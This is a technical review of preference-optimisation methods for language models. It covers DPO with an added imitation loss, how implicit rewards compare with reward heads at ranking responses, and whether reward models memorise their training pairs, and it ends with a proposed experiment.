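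These methods differ in more than imitation, so the comparison is only suggestive. SimPO without its division by response length is close to CPO without imitation, so comparing those two gives a narrower test. Starting from the Mistral base model, this version of SimPO scored 11.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and CPO scored 9.8%. Starting from the Mistral chat model, they scored 19.1% and 23.8%. Imitation seems to have hurt with the base model and helped with the chat model, though this version of SimPO also required a minimum margin, which CPO does not. For chat, the evidence ranges from a small gain with a very light imitation loss to a substantial disadvantage for methods that rely heavily on imitation.

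### When a likelier chosen response is a worse sign

If DPO's only problem were that it lowers the probability of chosen responses, the best models should be those that assign these responses the highest probability. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO and two related losses, using six settings for each loss, on 62,600 public pairs and on a private set of more than 100,000. At intervals during training, they measured the log-probability of held-out chosen responses and used a reward model to compare the policy's answers to 433 prompts with those of other models.

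The best answers usually came from policies in the middle of the range, not from those that gave the chosen responses the highest probability or those with the widest gap. For both model sizes, a curve that rises and then falls fitted the relation between log-probability and win rate with about a quarter less error than a straight line. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but that alone probably doesn't explain a reduction this large. However, the result depends on a reward model's judgement and pools policies that differ in other ways.

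Shi and colleagues then added an imitation loss to DPO, trying four weights at each of three values of β. Answer quality hardly changed when the loss had little effect on the probability of the chosen responses. When the loss raised that probability, quality did not reliably improve and sometimes fell. They conclude that imitation can be used to control the probability, which can be too high as well as too low.

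They attribute the middle optimum to diversity. Policies that gave the chosen responses a lower probability varied their phrasing more across prompts, and early in training this was associated with better answers. On two sets of trivia questions, which test factual recall, however, policies with higher log-probabilities scored better. This matches the results on GSM8K. Concentrating probability on known good text helps when a question has one right answer but can hurt when many answers would do.

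Meng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with SimPO. As they required a wider margin between the chosen and rejected responses, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell and the ranking of held-out pairs steadily improved. The quality of the model's own answers rose and then fell as the margin widened.

Shi and colleagues propose two measurements for finding the point at which the fall in probability becomes harmful. The first is the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. Under DPO, this entropy rose early in training as the model moved away from the chosen wording, then fell as the model concentrated on other tokens. The quality of its answers often began to fall at about the same time as the entropy. The second measurement is the total probability of those ten tokens, which declines when the model writes unlikely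 tokens more often. A developer could stop training when these declines begin, or adjust the imitation weight to avoid them.

### Current recipes and alternatives

According to Shi and colleagues, Meta and NVIDIA used the added loss in 2024 to train Llama 3.1 and Nemotron, respectively, in order to preserve formatting and stop the chosen responses from losing probability. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives a coefficient of 0.2. If Meta averaged the loss over tokens, that is a fifth of the weight Pang and colleagues used and the same as the weight Liu and colleagues used in their mathematics test.

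The combination is still standard advice for training models to reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it and gives settings for TRL, a widely used training library, that weight each loss at 1.0. The guide explains that a model trained with DPO alone may learn to tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning without learning to produce it, because the chosen solution can be very different from anything the model would write. That explanation doesn't fit the experiments behind the recipe, in which the model had written most of the chosen solutions itself. Displacement is a better explanation because it can affect responses the model was already likely to write.

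Online DPO is another way to limit the damage. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* describes it as using a reward model to rank new pairs that the current policy generates during training. If displacement moves probability from "No" to "Yes", the policy soon starts to write "Yes", and the reward model can rank that answer lower.

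## How well a language model's own probabilities rank responses

Most tests of DPO with an added imitation loss evaluate the responses the trained model writes. The model's probabilities can also rank responses from other sources, as they do in DPO's implicit reward. The simplest way to see how much imitation contributes to such a ranking is to look at models trained by imitation alone.

### Imitation alone as a ranker

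Askell and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on nine tasks. For each task, one copy of the model learned to imitate the better response in each pair, and another copy, with a reward head, learned from the ranking loss. They ranked responses with the imitation model by average log-probability per token, because a sum would favour shorter responses.

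The ranking loss did much better on three tasks where quality is a matter of degree: picking the better summary of an article, the most sensible continuation in HellaSwag, and the more pleasant of two similar scenarios (the Utilitarianism part of the Ethics benchmark). The two methods were about equal on six tasks with right and wrong answers: writing Python functions that pass their tests, supplying the last word of a passage (the Lambada benchmark), and the other four Ethics sets, which ask, for example, whether an action is morally acceptable.

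Askell and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of examples. A developer who relies on imitation must either use only the best responses, which leaves little data, or imitate many mediocre ones. If a middling summary is preferred in one pair and rejected in another, a network trained with the ranking loss can learn that it is better than one summary and worse than the other. The imitation loss trains the network to write the middling summary because it was preferred in the first pair, and does not use its rejection in the second.

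The format of most of the right-or-wrong tasks also helped imitation. In the four Ethics sets, the network only has to choose between two labels. If each label is one token, with scores z_right and z_wrong, and no other token has a noticeable probability, the imitation loss is

    −log p(right) = log(1 + exp(z_wrong − z_right))

This is the ranking loss, with token scores in place of rewards. Making the right label more likely necessarily makes the wrong one less likely, so a model trained by imitation learns the comparison without training on the wrong label. Lambada is similar, since making one word more likely makes the rest of the vocabulary less likely overall. A summary is one of an enormous number of possible texts, and making it more likely has little effect on how any two of the others compare.

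The code task is therefore better evidence for imitation, because a function is free text. Askell and colleagues collected about 500,000 functions, had models write new versions of them, and ran the tests to see which worked. The imitation and ranking models then each ranked 100 versions of every held-out function, and their first choices were correct about equally often. The researchers suggest that imitation did better relative to ranking here than in experiments on mathematics because the models had already seen a lot of Python before this training. Some of the ranking models chose worse functions when they had more versions to choose from.

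The imitation models in these experiments never trained on the rejected responses, and they ranked responses by token probabilities instead of with a reward head. Either difference could explain the large gap on summaries. DPO helps to separate the two because it trains token probabilities with the ranking loss.

### Supervised fine-tuning as reward learning

A theoretical argument seems to give imitation more credit. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, claim that supervised fine-tuning, which is training on the imitation loss, is a special case of learning an implicit reward. They start from a policy π that should write like an expert while staying close to the starting model:

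    minimise D(π, expert) + β KL(π, π_ref)

D is a measure of the difference between the two distributions of text. They prove that solving this problem is equivalent to searching for a reward function r. If D is the total variation distance, the search becomes

    minimise  [highest value of reward − β KL that any policy can reach]
              − [average reward of the expert's responses]

This expression also appeared in the argument about pessimism, where it equalled β times the imitation loss, up to a constant. Fitting the expert's responses therefore amounts to finding a reward function that scores those responses highly compared with everything else the model might write.

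The derivation depends on several choices. Wang, Cheng and colleagues replace imitation learning's traditional bonus for varied behaviour with the KL penalty. They assume that the starting policy is already optimal for the starting reward, and they treat the expected return after a response has ended as a constant. Other choices of D lead to losses other than the usual one. With the usual scaling, the formula in the total variation step holds only while rewards stay between −1/2 and 1/2, but ordinary fine-tuning can keep raising the reward of the expert's responses above 1/2.

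Even if this argument is correct, it doesn't show that the reward learned by imitation ranks responses as people would. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), including a policy trained to imitate the rejected responses. The practical benefits that Wang, Cheng and colleagues report concern the responses the policy generates. In one case, a lower learning rate during fine-tuning raised the win rate after DPO from 15.6% to 21.5%.

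Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *UFT*, connect the two kinds of training more directly. They give every expert response the highest possible score, 1, and minimise

    (σ(implicit reward) − 1)²

Like the imitation loss, this loss falls as the response becomes more likely, which *UFT* offers as a heuristic proof that its loss can replace the imitation loss. But a dataset in which every response has the top score contains no comparisons. *UFT* gets them by adding a second dataset, in which responses have different scores.

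### Two responses unlike the examples

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the network can change each one's score independently. The network is trained to imitate one of them, A, for one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1.

| | A (imitated) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Probability after | 0.697 | 0.227 | 0.076 |
| Implicit reward divided by β | +0.33 | −0.57 | −0.27 |

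The probabilities rank B above C, and the implicit rewards reverse that order. Neither ranking reflects quality. The imitation gradient lowers the score of each response other than the chosen one in proportion to that response's probability, so B's score falls more than C's only because B was more likely at the start.

In a real network, responses share parameters, so imitation can carry over to new text. A model that imitates accurate and polite answers may become more likely to write similar answers, and so rank them above careless ones. This helps when one of the two responses being compared resembles the examples more closely, but it helps little when both are bad answers unlike the examples, even if one is harmless and the other is dangerous.

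Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred responses from a preference dataset. The models did not become significantly better at giving the preferred response the higher probability. The researchers do not find this surprising, because the training contained no information about the relative quality of the two responses.

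### Probabilities after DPO

Chen and colleagues define "ranking accuracy" as the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher probability. They measured it for many public models, using up to 1,000 pairs from each dataset. The table shows two model families, each with a pretrained model, a version trained by imitation, and that version after further training with DPO. HH is Anthropic's data on helpfulness, and AlpacaFarm is a set of pairs that several people judged.

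| Model | HH, average per token | HH, whole response | AlpacaFarm, average per token | AlpacaFarm, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.9% | 45.8% | 53.2% | 40.6% |
| Zephyr, imitation | 49.5% | 46.2% | 54.5% | 41.5% |
| Zephyr, then DPO | 50.9% | 46.5% | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 46.3% | 53.0% | 42.1% |
| Tulu 2, imitation | 51.8% | 46.7% | 53.2% | 41.9% |
| Tulu 2, then DPO | 51.4% | 46.1% | 53.4% | 42.1% |

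Neither imitation nor DPO made a clear difference. The figures for whole responses are below 50% largely because preferred responses tend to be longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities. Averaging over tokens corrects for much of this, but the models then do little better than chance. They did much better on one dataset of synthetic pairs, where even GPT-2, a small and old model, reached 81.5% with averaging. The probabilities can therefore separate some kinds of good and bad responses without preference training.

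The low accuracy after DPO seems odd, since DPO trains on comparisons. Chen and colleagues trace it to the starting model. Let c be the log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one under π_ref. They prove that the trained policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one exactly when

    L_DPO ≤ log(1 + exp(−βc))

With β at 0.1, DPO has to bring the loss down to 0.313 or less to reverse the order of a pair with c = 10, and to 0.0067 or less for a pair with c = 50. In one of their training pairs, the chosen response is a long paragraph of advice about choosing a VPN service, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." This pair has a c of 457.6, so reversing its order would require a loss of about 10⁻²⁰.

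In practice, training stops long before that. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH. When its validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the pairs it had first ranked wrongly were in the right order. Other model sizes gave similar results. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the gap in pairs that were already in the right order.

Perfect training would not correct every pair either. If a share α of people prefer the chosen response, the ideal DPO policy multiplies the starting odds between the two responses by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). When three out of four people prefer it and β is 0.1, the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is enough to correct a pair only if c is below 11. The ideal policy would still do far better than real ones. For the DPO version of Zephyr on AlpacaFarm, Chen and colleagues calculated an ideal accuracy of between 86% and 100%,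 depending on β, with averaging over tokens, compared with an actual accuracy of 54%.

As Chen and colleagues point out, none of these figures is the accuracy of the implicit reward. The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed since training began, so it starts at zero for both responses in a pair, whatever their lengths. It ranks a pair correctly when the pair's loss is below 0.693, while the model's own probabilities may not do so until the loss is thousands of times smaller. The implicit reward must have misranked the VPN pair in at least one of three training runs, because the pair's loss averaged 3.05 across them.

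### The implicit reward against a separate head

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the implicit reward with an ordinary reward head in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three base models on each of three preference datasets, then tested them on new pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others. They repeated each run three times and tuned the two methods separately. The table averages the results over the three training datasets.

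| Base model | Familiar data, implicit reward | Familiar data, reward head | Unfamiliar data, implicit reward | Unfamiliar data, reward head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

Neither method had an advantage on familiar data, but the reward head scored higher on unfamiliar data in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 3 points on average.

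Two further tests with Gemma 2B each changed one thing. One switched the texts being summarized from Reddit posts to news articles. The other kept the same prompts but used responses written by a different model, Llama 3 8B. The reward head was more accurate both times. However, when Gemma 2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between two chatbots, the implicit reward averaged 60.1% on RewardBench and the reward head 56.3%.

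Razin and colleagues made the same comparison with six chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested changes of wording separately from changes of subject. They trained the models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and evaluated them on the original test responses, on paraphrases and French or Spanish translations of those responses, and on pairs about mathematics and code. They also trained a second series of models on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical pairs.

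| Training data | Test data | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

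In the fifth row, both kinds of model had almost perfect accuracy on new pairs from RewardMATH, but on mathematical pairs from another benchmark the implicit reward fell to chance while the reward head's accuracy did not fall. In the third row the implicit reward did better, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Lin and colleagues got the opposite result in a similar test. Their Gemma 2B models, also trained on UltraFeedback, scored 83.0% with a reward head and 71.7% with the implicit reward on the reasoning part of RewardBench. It is therefore unsettled which score generalizes better to a new subject.

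The two studies also disagree about familiar data. On UltraFeedback, the reward head beat DPO by more than 10 points in one study and by less than 3 in the other. Lin and colleagues trained DPO for two passes through the data and the reward head for only one, which may explain part of the difference. Razin and colleagues report that their results held at other learning rates and values of β.

### Why the exact words matter

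To isolate the effect of wording, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and trained models to prefer agreement. Models with a reward head and models with an implicit reward both learned to rank these eight responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the reward head was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had made the implicit reward favor the paraphrases that disagree.

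An example with one-word answers shows part of the cause. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.5, "No" with 0.2, "Sure" with 0.2 and "Nope" with 0.1. A small DPO step raises the language head's score for "Yes" by d and lowers its score for "No" by d. Because probabilities add up to one, the log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" both fall by about 0.3d. "Sure" therefore loses reward even though it means the same as the preferred answer, and its reward is still equal to that of "Nope".

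Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the hidden representations stay fixed, every response is one token long, and both kinds of model can fit the training pairs. The implicit reward is then exactly 50% accurate on pairs of words that were not in the training data, counting ties as half right, whereas the reward head can still use the words' representations to rank them. In longer responses, tokens also affect each other through context, and training can then shift the rewards of new wordings in favor of the worse response, as it did in the experiment.

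The weakness comes from using the probability of the response's own words as the score, not from the language head itself. Razin and colleagues also tested reward models that score a response by the probability of "Yes", like the verifiers of Zhang and colleagues, and these performed about as well on new wording as the models with a reward head. Dropping the reference model from the formula did not remove the weakness, and neither did training the reward head on the representations of every token.

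Imitation may have ranked summaries poorly partly for the same reason, since Askell and colleagues also scored responses by the probability of the words in them. But DPO's implicit reward was only slightly less accurate than a reward head in most of Lin and colleagues' tests, whereas imitation was far behind. This suggests that the lack of rejected responses hurt imitation more than the scoring method did, although the tasks and models differed too much for a firm conclusion.

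### What adding imitation to DPO might change

Under the assumptions of Razin and colleagues' theorem, an added imitation loss would lower the score of every word it does not imitate in proportion to that word's probability. "Sure" would fall further than "Nope" only because it started out more likely, so the implicit reward would wrongly rank "Sure" below "Nope". Imitation would break the tie between them, but the ranking would reflect the starting model's probabilities rather than people's preferences.

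The calculation holds the shared layers fixed. In a full training run, imitation might better preserve their representations, as it seems to do in some two-headed models, which could improve the ranking. Imitation might also make the model depend more on familiar wording. Lin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Razin and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward with and without an added imitation loss. This test would be easy to run because the paraphrased and translated pairs already exist and it would need only a few values of the imitation weight.

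Better responses from the policy are no substitute for measuring how well its probabilities rank responses. When Pang and colleagues added imitation to DPO, for example, the gains in mathematics were in the accuracy of solutions that the model wrote itself. The quality of a model's writing depends on the few responses to which it gives most of its probability, whereas ranking often depends on the difference between two responses that it would almost never write.

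A model can rank responses accurately and still be unable to generate correct ones. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked the correct route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a model with a reward head. Yet the model never produced a correct route when asked to write one. They also prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With a margin of 0.5 and β at 0.1, that limit is about 148, so a model that started with one correct answer in a billion attempts would still almost never write one.

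Response quality and ranking accuracy can also move in opposite directions during training. Chen and colleagues tracked both for a model trained with DPO, using its probabilities to rank pairs and GPT-4 to judge its responses. Both improved at first, but later the ranking kept improving while the responses got worse, even though the loss on test data was still falling.

A better ranker can still lead to a better policy if its scores are used to label new training data. Lin and colleagues had a DPO-trained policy write new responses, then used either its own implicit reward or a separate reward head to pick the best and worst for further training. After two rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with the reward head.

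## Whether reward models memorise preferred responses

The rival view is that the imitation loss rewards resemblance to responses the network has already seen. If so, the loss should help a reward model rank its training pairs but not new ones. Testing this requires separating three things that people call memorisation.

Suppose a network has trained on a pair in which "The capital is Canberra" beat "The capital is Sydney". Its language head may have learned to reproduce the chosen response word for word. Its reward head may have learned the verdict, so that it ranks this pair correctly only because the pair was in the training data. Or the network may have learned a shortcut, such as scoring longer responses higher, that it also applies to new pairs. The imitation loss trains the network to reproduce chosen responses, but its effect on verdicts and shortcuts is an open question.

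### Reproducing the text

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) gave models the start of a training example and compared their continuations with the original. They counted an example as memorised if the model's continuation nearly matched the original but the continuation from a control model that had not trained on the data did not.

In one study, a model fine-tuned directly on about 3,500 code examples memorised 17.6% of them. When the same examples were used to train only the reward model, the policy that learned from its scores memorised 0.9%. IPO (identity preference optimization), like DPO, trains the policy directly on preference data. In the same study, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with IPO memorised 18.2% of the examples, and a 7-billion-parameter model memorised 19.5%. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) likewise concludes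 that models trained with DPO reveal more about which preference data they learned from than models trained by reinforcement learning.

The policy can learn very little from a score about the wording of the reward model's training examples. But training a two-headed reward model also fine-tunes its language head directly on the chosen responses, so that head might reproduce them about as often as a directly fine-tuned model does, depending on the imitation weight and the number of passes through the data. This is a privacy risk if the developer publishes the model, but it isn't evidence about whether the model's scores are accurate.

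Pappu and colleagues' results also show why a reward model's scores on its training examples are weak evidence that it remembers individual labels. In one dataset, the researchers labelled about 1,500 examples as good and about 1,500 as bad. Reward models trained on these examples scored the good ones clearly higher, and a reward model trained on other data did not. However, every good example contained one of 100 invented file paths, each used about 15 times, so the models could have learned the paths without remembering any single example.

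### Measuring memory for verdicts

To find out whether a model remembers a particular example, researchers can compare models that trained on it with models that did not. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 small language models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. An example's counterfactual memorisation is the average performance of the models that trained on it minus that of the others. Unusual text, such as tables and passages in capital letters, had the highest values. Documents with many near-duplicates had low values, because a model trained without one copy had usually trained on another.

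Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied the same idea to verdicts:

    CM = average p when the pair is in the training data
         − average p when the pair is held out

Here p is the Bradley-Terry probability that the model gives to the correct ordering. These invented values show how to read the measure:

| Pair | Average p, trained on | Average p, held out | CM |
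|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed answer beat a one-line answer | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| A one-word answer beat a long answer | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| One political opinion beat another | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The models rank the one-word answer correctly only if they have trained on that pair, so they have memorised which answer was preferred. The other two pairs have low values for opposite reasons. The models can rank the detailed answer correctly without training on that pair, and they hardly learn the political one. A low value doesn't rule out a shortcut, since a model that always prefers the longer answer would also produce the first row.

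CM can be high even when training on a pair doesn't change which response scores higher. If the chosen response leads by 1 when the pair is held out and by 5 when the model has trained on it, p rises from 0.731 to 0.993, and CM is 0.26. This complicates any study of a mixed loss, because where the ranking and imitation gradients conflict, imitation limits how far apart the scores can move. That would lower CM even if the model had memorised which response was preferred in just as many pairs. Counting correct orderings as well as averaging p would avoid the problem.

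### What reward models remember without a mixed loss

Verhoeven and colleagues used two collections of conversations between people and chat models. PRISM has about 57,900 preference pairs, with responses from 21 models. Community has about 137,000 pairs, with all responses from one model. For each collection, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of 25 subsets, so that every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from 5. They then trained a small network to predict each pair's results from features such as length, politeness and the model that wrote each response, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

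The reward models memorised many easy pairs. In PRISM, users scored every response from 1 to 100, so the gap between two scores shows how strong a preference was. This gap contributed about three times as much to predictions on training pairs as to those on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal model would use general rules for obvious pairs and memorise only the difficult ones.

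The training loss may have caused some of this. For PRISM, it included a margin based on the users' scores, a technique from Meta's Llama 2 that pushes the rewards further apart when the preference was stronger. Because CM rises as that gap widens, some of it may reflect wider gaps on pairs the models would have ranked correctly anyway. But Community has no such scores, and its loss apparently had no margin. The researchers instead estimated preference strength from prompts that several users had seen. Preference strength was still the strongest predictor of memorisation in Community.

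The reward models also picked up artefacts of how the data was collected. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which chat model wrote a response. The reward models learned which chat models users usually preferred, then had to memorise the pairs in which one of those lost. In Community, they memorised pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Most of those users had joined in a separate recruitment wave, but their English and their topics did not differ from those of other users.

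Length and compliance had the opposite pattern, with more influence on held-out pairs than on training pairs. On new pairs, the models tended to prefer the response that was longer or more complex, and the one that did what the user asked. They had to memorise exceptions, such as pairs where the preferred response was a refusal or a single word. A shortcut can therefore create a need for memorisation, because the model has to learn each exception separately.

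The reward stage of this training had no imitation loss, only the ranking loss, the PRISM margins and a term that kept the scores centred. But before that stage, each network was trained for one pass to imitate the chosen responses. No network skipped this step for comparison, so the results can't show whether the imitation increased or reduced memorisation.

The estimates for individual pairs are also noisy, because each pair was held out from only five models. The researchers held out whole users, so those five models had not trained on the user's other preferences either. Some of what looks like memory for a pair may therefore be knowledge of the user's tastes, although the values varied much more within users than between them. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave results that correlated strongly with these.

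### A second pass through the data

Verhoeven and colleagues trained their reward models for three passes, more than needed, to study memorisation. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, as it would if the models had memorised the pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs was best after the first pass and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community.

The technical report for Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a 111-billion-parameter language model, describes much worse results, with high memorisation in reward models and a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch" (a second pass over the same data). It gives no figures for the collapse. Cohere therefore trained its reward model in two stages on different data, first with one pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples and then more gently on about 350,000 high-quality ones. The report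 describes a ranking loss with no imitation term, so a reward model can evidently memorise without one.

The collapse does not always happen. In experiments in *RewardBench 2* (2025) with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, a second pass improved accuracy in some configurations and a third brought no strong benefit. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), five passes did not significantly lower accuracy on held-out pairs.

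Some of the disagreement may come from what people measure. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) notes that a reward model's loss on test data can get worse after one pass through the training data. Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. If a model scores the rejected response 1 point above the chosen one and that gap grows to 5, the ranking loss rises from 1.31 to 5.01, but the pair still counts as one error.

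A single pass over the data can also repeat the same response many times. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI asked people to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in one pass.

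Adding an imitation loss to such data would create a further problem, because the number of times the network had copied a response would indicate its exact rank. The best of nine responses is the chosen one in eight pairs, so the network would copy it eight times. It would copy the second-best seven times and the worst never.

### The familiarity hypothesis

These observations suggest how imitation could make memorisation worse. Copying a chosen response makes it more probable. If the hidden representation reflects that increase, the reward head could learn to give familiar responses high scores. This would separate the training pairs well, since the network has copied only one response in each, but it would help little with new pairs, in which both responses are unfamiliar.

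In DPO, familiarity raises the score automatically, because making a response more probable raises its implicit reward. In a two-headed model, familiarity affects the score only if the reward head learns the link, and whether it does is the untested part of the hypothesis.

Suppose the reward head scores each response for visible quality and adds 3 points if the network has copied it. In one training pair, the chosen response scores 1 point lower for quality than the rejected one. The bonus puts it 2 points ahead, so p is 0.88. If the pair is held out, the chosen response gets no bonus and stays 1 point behind, so p is 0.27. CM for this pair is the difference, 0.61.

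The bonus could also weaken the network's training on quality. If the chosen response leads by only 0.5 on quality, the ranking loss has a gradient factor of 0.378. The bonus raises the lead to 3.5 and reduces the factor to 0.029, so the training pair contributes about a thirteenth as much to learning quality.

In a single pass through unrelated pairs, the network computes the ranking loss for each pair before it has learned to imitate the chosen response. Neither response is familiar yet, so familiarity can't help the reward head tell them apart. It could help in a second pass, in ranked lists where responses recur, or after an earlier stage that imitated the same responses, as in Verhoeven and colleagues' training. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a mixed loss will do little harm in a single pass over new responses and more harm when responses repeat.

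Some evidence suggests that a reward head could detect familiarity, though only faintly. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell from a model's hidden representations whether a text had been in its training data. A linear probe, like a simple reward head, computes a weighted sum. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best probe scored 0.78 on pretraining text, but the best scores on two sets of text from the later training of a chat model were only 0.55 and 0.61. Both of these scores came from the second-to-last layer, and the signal was weaker at the last layer, which a reward head normally uses.

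These probes could not change the finished network, but a ranking loss can change the shared layers as well as the head, so it might strengthen a weak signal that helped to separate the training pairs. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues found that the difference between training and unseen examples grew as they fine-tuned a model for more passes over the training examples.

There is also evidence that a language model's probabilities can influence the scores of a reward model built on it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, while models built on Gemma did so for words about love and friendship. The log-probabilities of the original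 language models differed in the same way. The difference persisted when the researchers trained reward models from both families on identical preference data.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that all ten reward models tested gave higher scores to more common English words when the prompt asked for the best thing. Common words also tend to be more positive, and after the researchers controlled for that, the effect remained in only two models. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, eight models still favoured common words after the same control.

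For full responses, reward is only weakly related to probability under a language model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) scored 4,800 responses with five reward models and measured each response's log-probability under ten language models. To isolate each language model's own style, they subtracted the median log-probability under the other nine. The average absolute correlation between this difference and reward was 0.08 to 0.12, although some combinations reached 0.2 to 0.4. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in how the responses rank.

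None of these studies varied the weight on an imitation loss. They show that a score can reflect the probability a language model assigns to a response, but preferring common words or one model's style is different from recognising a particular training response.

### The opposite prediction

Others expect imitation to reduce memorisation. Askell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues suggest that it makes a network rely less on trivial or accidental features of the data. If the shared layers must keep predicting text well, they may be less able to memorise an arbitrary preference for each pair.

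The indirect evidence weakly suggests that imitation does not make reward models memorise preferred responses. Yang and colleagues' two-headed model still performed well after they flipped a quarter of the labels, which would be surprising if imitation had helped it memorise the wrong ones. Imitating generic text also gave much of the benefit of imitating chosen responses, although it cannot make any response in the pairs familiar. However, the added loss did not reduce the preference for long, well-formatted answers in Duan and colleagues' tests. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of Alpaca with plain LLaMA also counts slightly against imitation, but it did not involve a mixed loss.

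No published study appears to have measured memorisation under a mixed loss directly. Verhoeven and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had studied memorisation in reward models at all before them. The two hypotheses do make different predictions about what such a study would find:

| Measurement | If imitation adds a familiarity signal | If imitation blocks shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
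| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Unchanged or lower | Higher |
| Counterfactual memorisation | Higher, especially after repeated passes | Lower |
| Scores of copied responses | Higher when the network copies chosen responses, lower when it copies rejected ones | Little affected by copying |
| Effect of copying generic text | No increase in memorisation | Much of the same benefit |

Copying the rejected responses is the most informative case. Familiarity would then identify the worse response in every training pair, and the reward head could use it just as easily by scoring familiar text lower. If it does, the correlation between a response's score and its log-probability should change sign. If imitation instead works by preserving knowledge of language, copying rejected responses should help about as much as copying chosen ones, and the sign should not depend on which the network copied.

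### A test that could separate the hypotheses

A suitable experiment would train four versions of the same two-headed model. Three would have an imitation loss, on the chosen responses, the rejected responses or generic text, and the fourth would have none. All four would use the same ranking loss and preference pairs. The amount of copied text and the strength of the imitation gradient should match across the first three, because Yang and colleagues found that giving the imitation loss too large a weight removed most of its benefit on some tests. The starting network should not already have been trained to imitate the responses in the pairs. Each version should be trained for one pass and for three, since the familiarity hypothesis predicts a difference between the two.

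Measuring counterfactual memorisation requires several models per version, but fewer than 25 would be enough. The uncertainty in the difference between two averages depends on 1/a + 1/b, where a is the number of models that trained on a pair and b is the number that did not. This sum is 0.25 for the 20 and 5 models in Verhoeven and colleagues' study, and also for 8 and 8, so 16 models that each train on a random half of the pairs would give about the same precision. The disadvantage is that each model would see half of the data instead of four fifths. The four versions would need 64 models in total, and saving each one after its first pass would cover both training lengths.

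Another way to test for memorisation would be to flip some of the training labels at random. A model that ranks a flipped pair according to its false label has probably memorised the pair, since general rules about quality would usually favour the other response. The familiarity hypothesis predicts that copying the falsely chosen responses would make such rankings more common.

A correlation between score and log-probability does not by itself show that the reward head relies on familiarity. In ordinary training, the ranking loss raises the scores of chosen responses while the imitation loss raises their probabilities, so the two would be correlated in the training pairs anyway. Fein and colleagues' method of subtracting a baseline would remove differences in how predictable the responses were to begin with, but not the correlation created by training.

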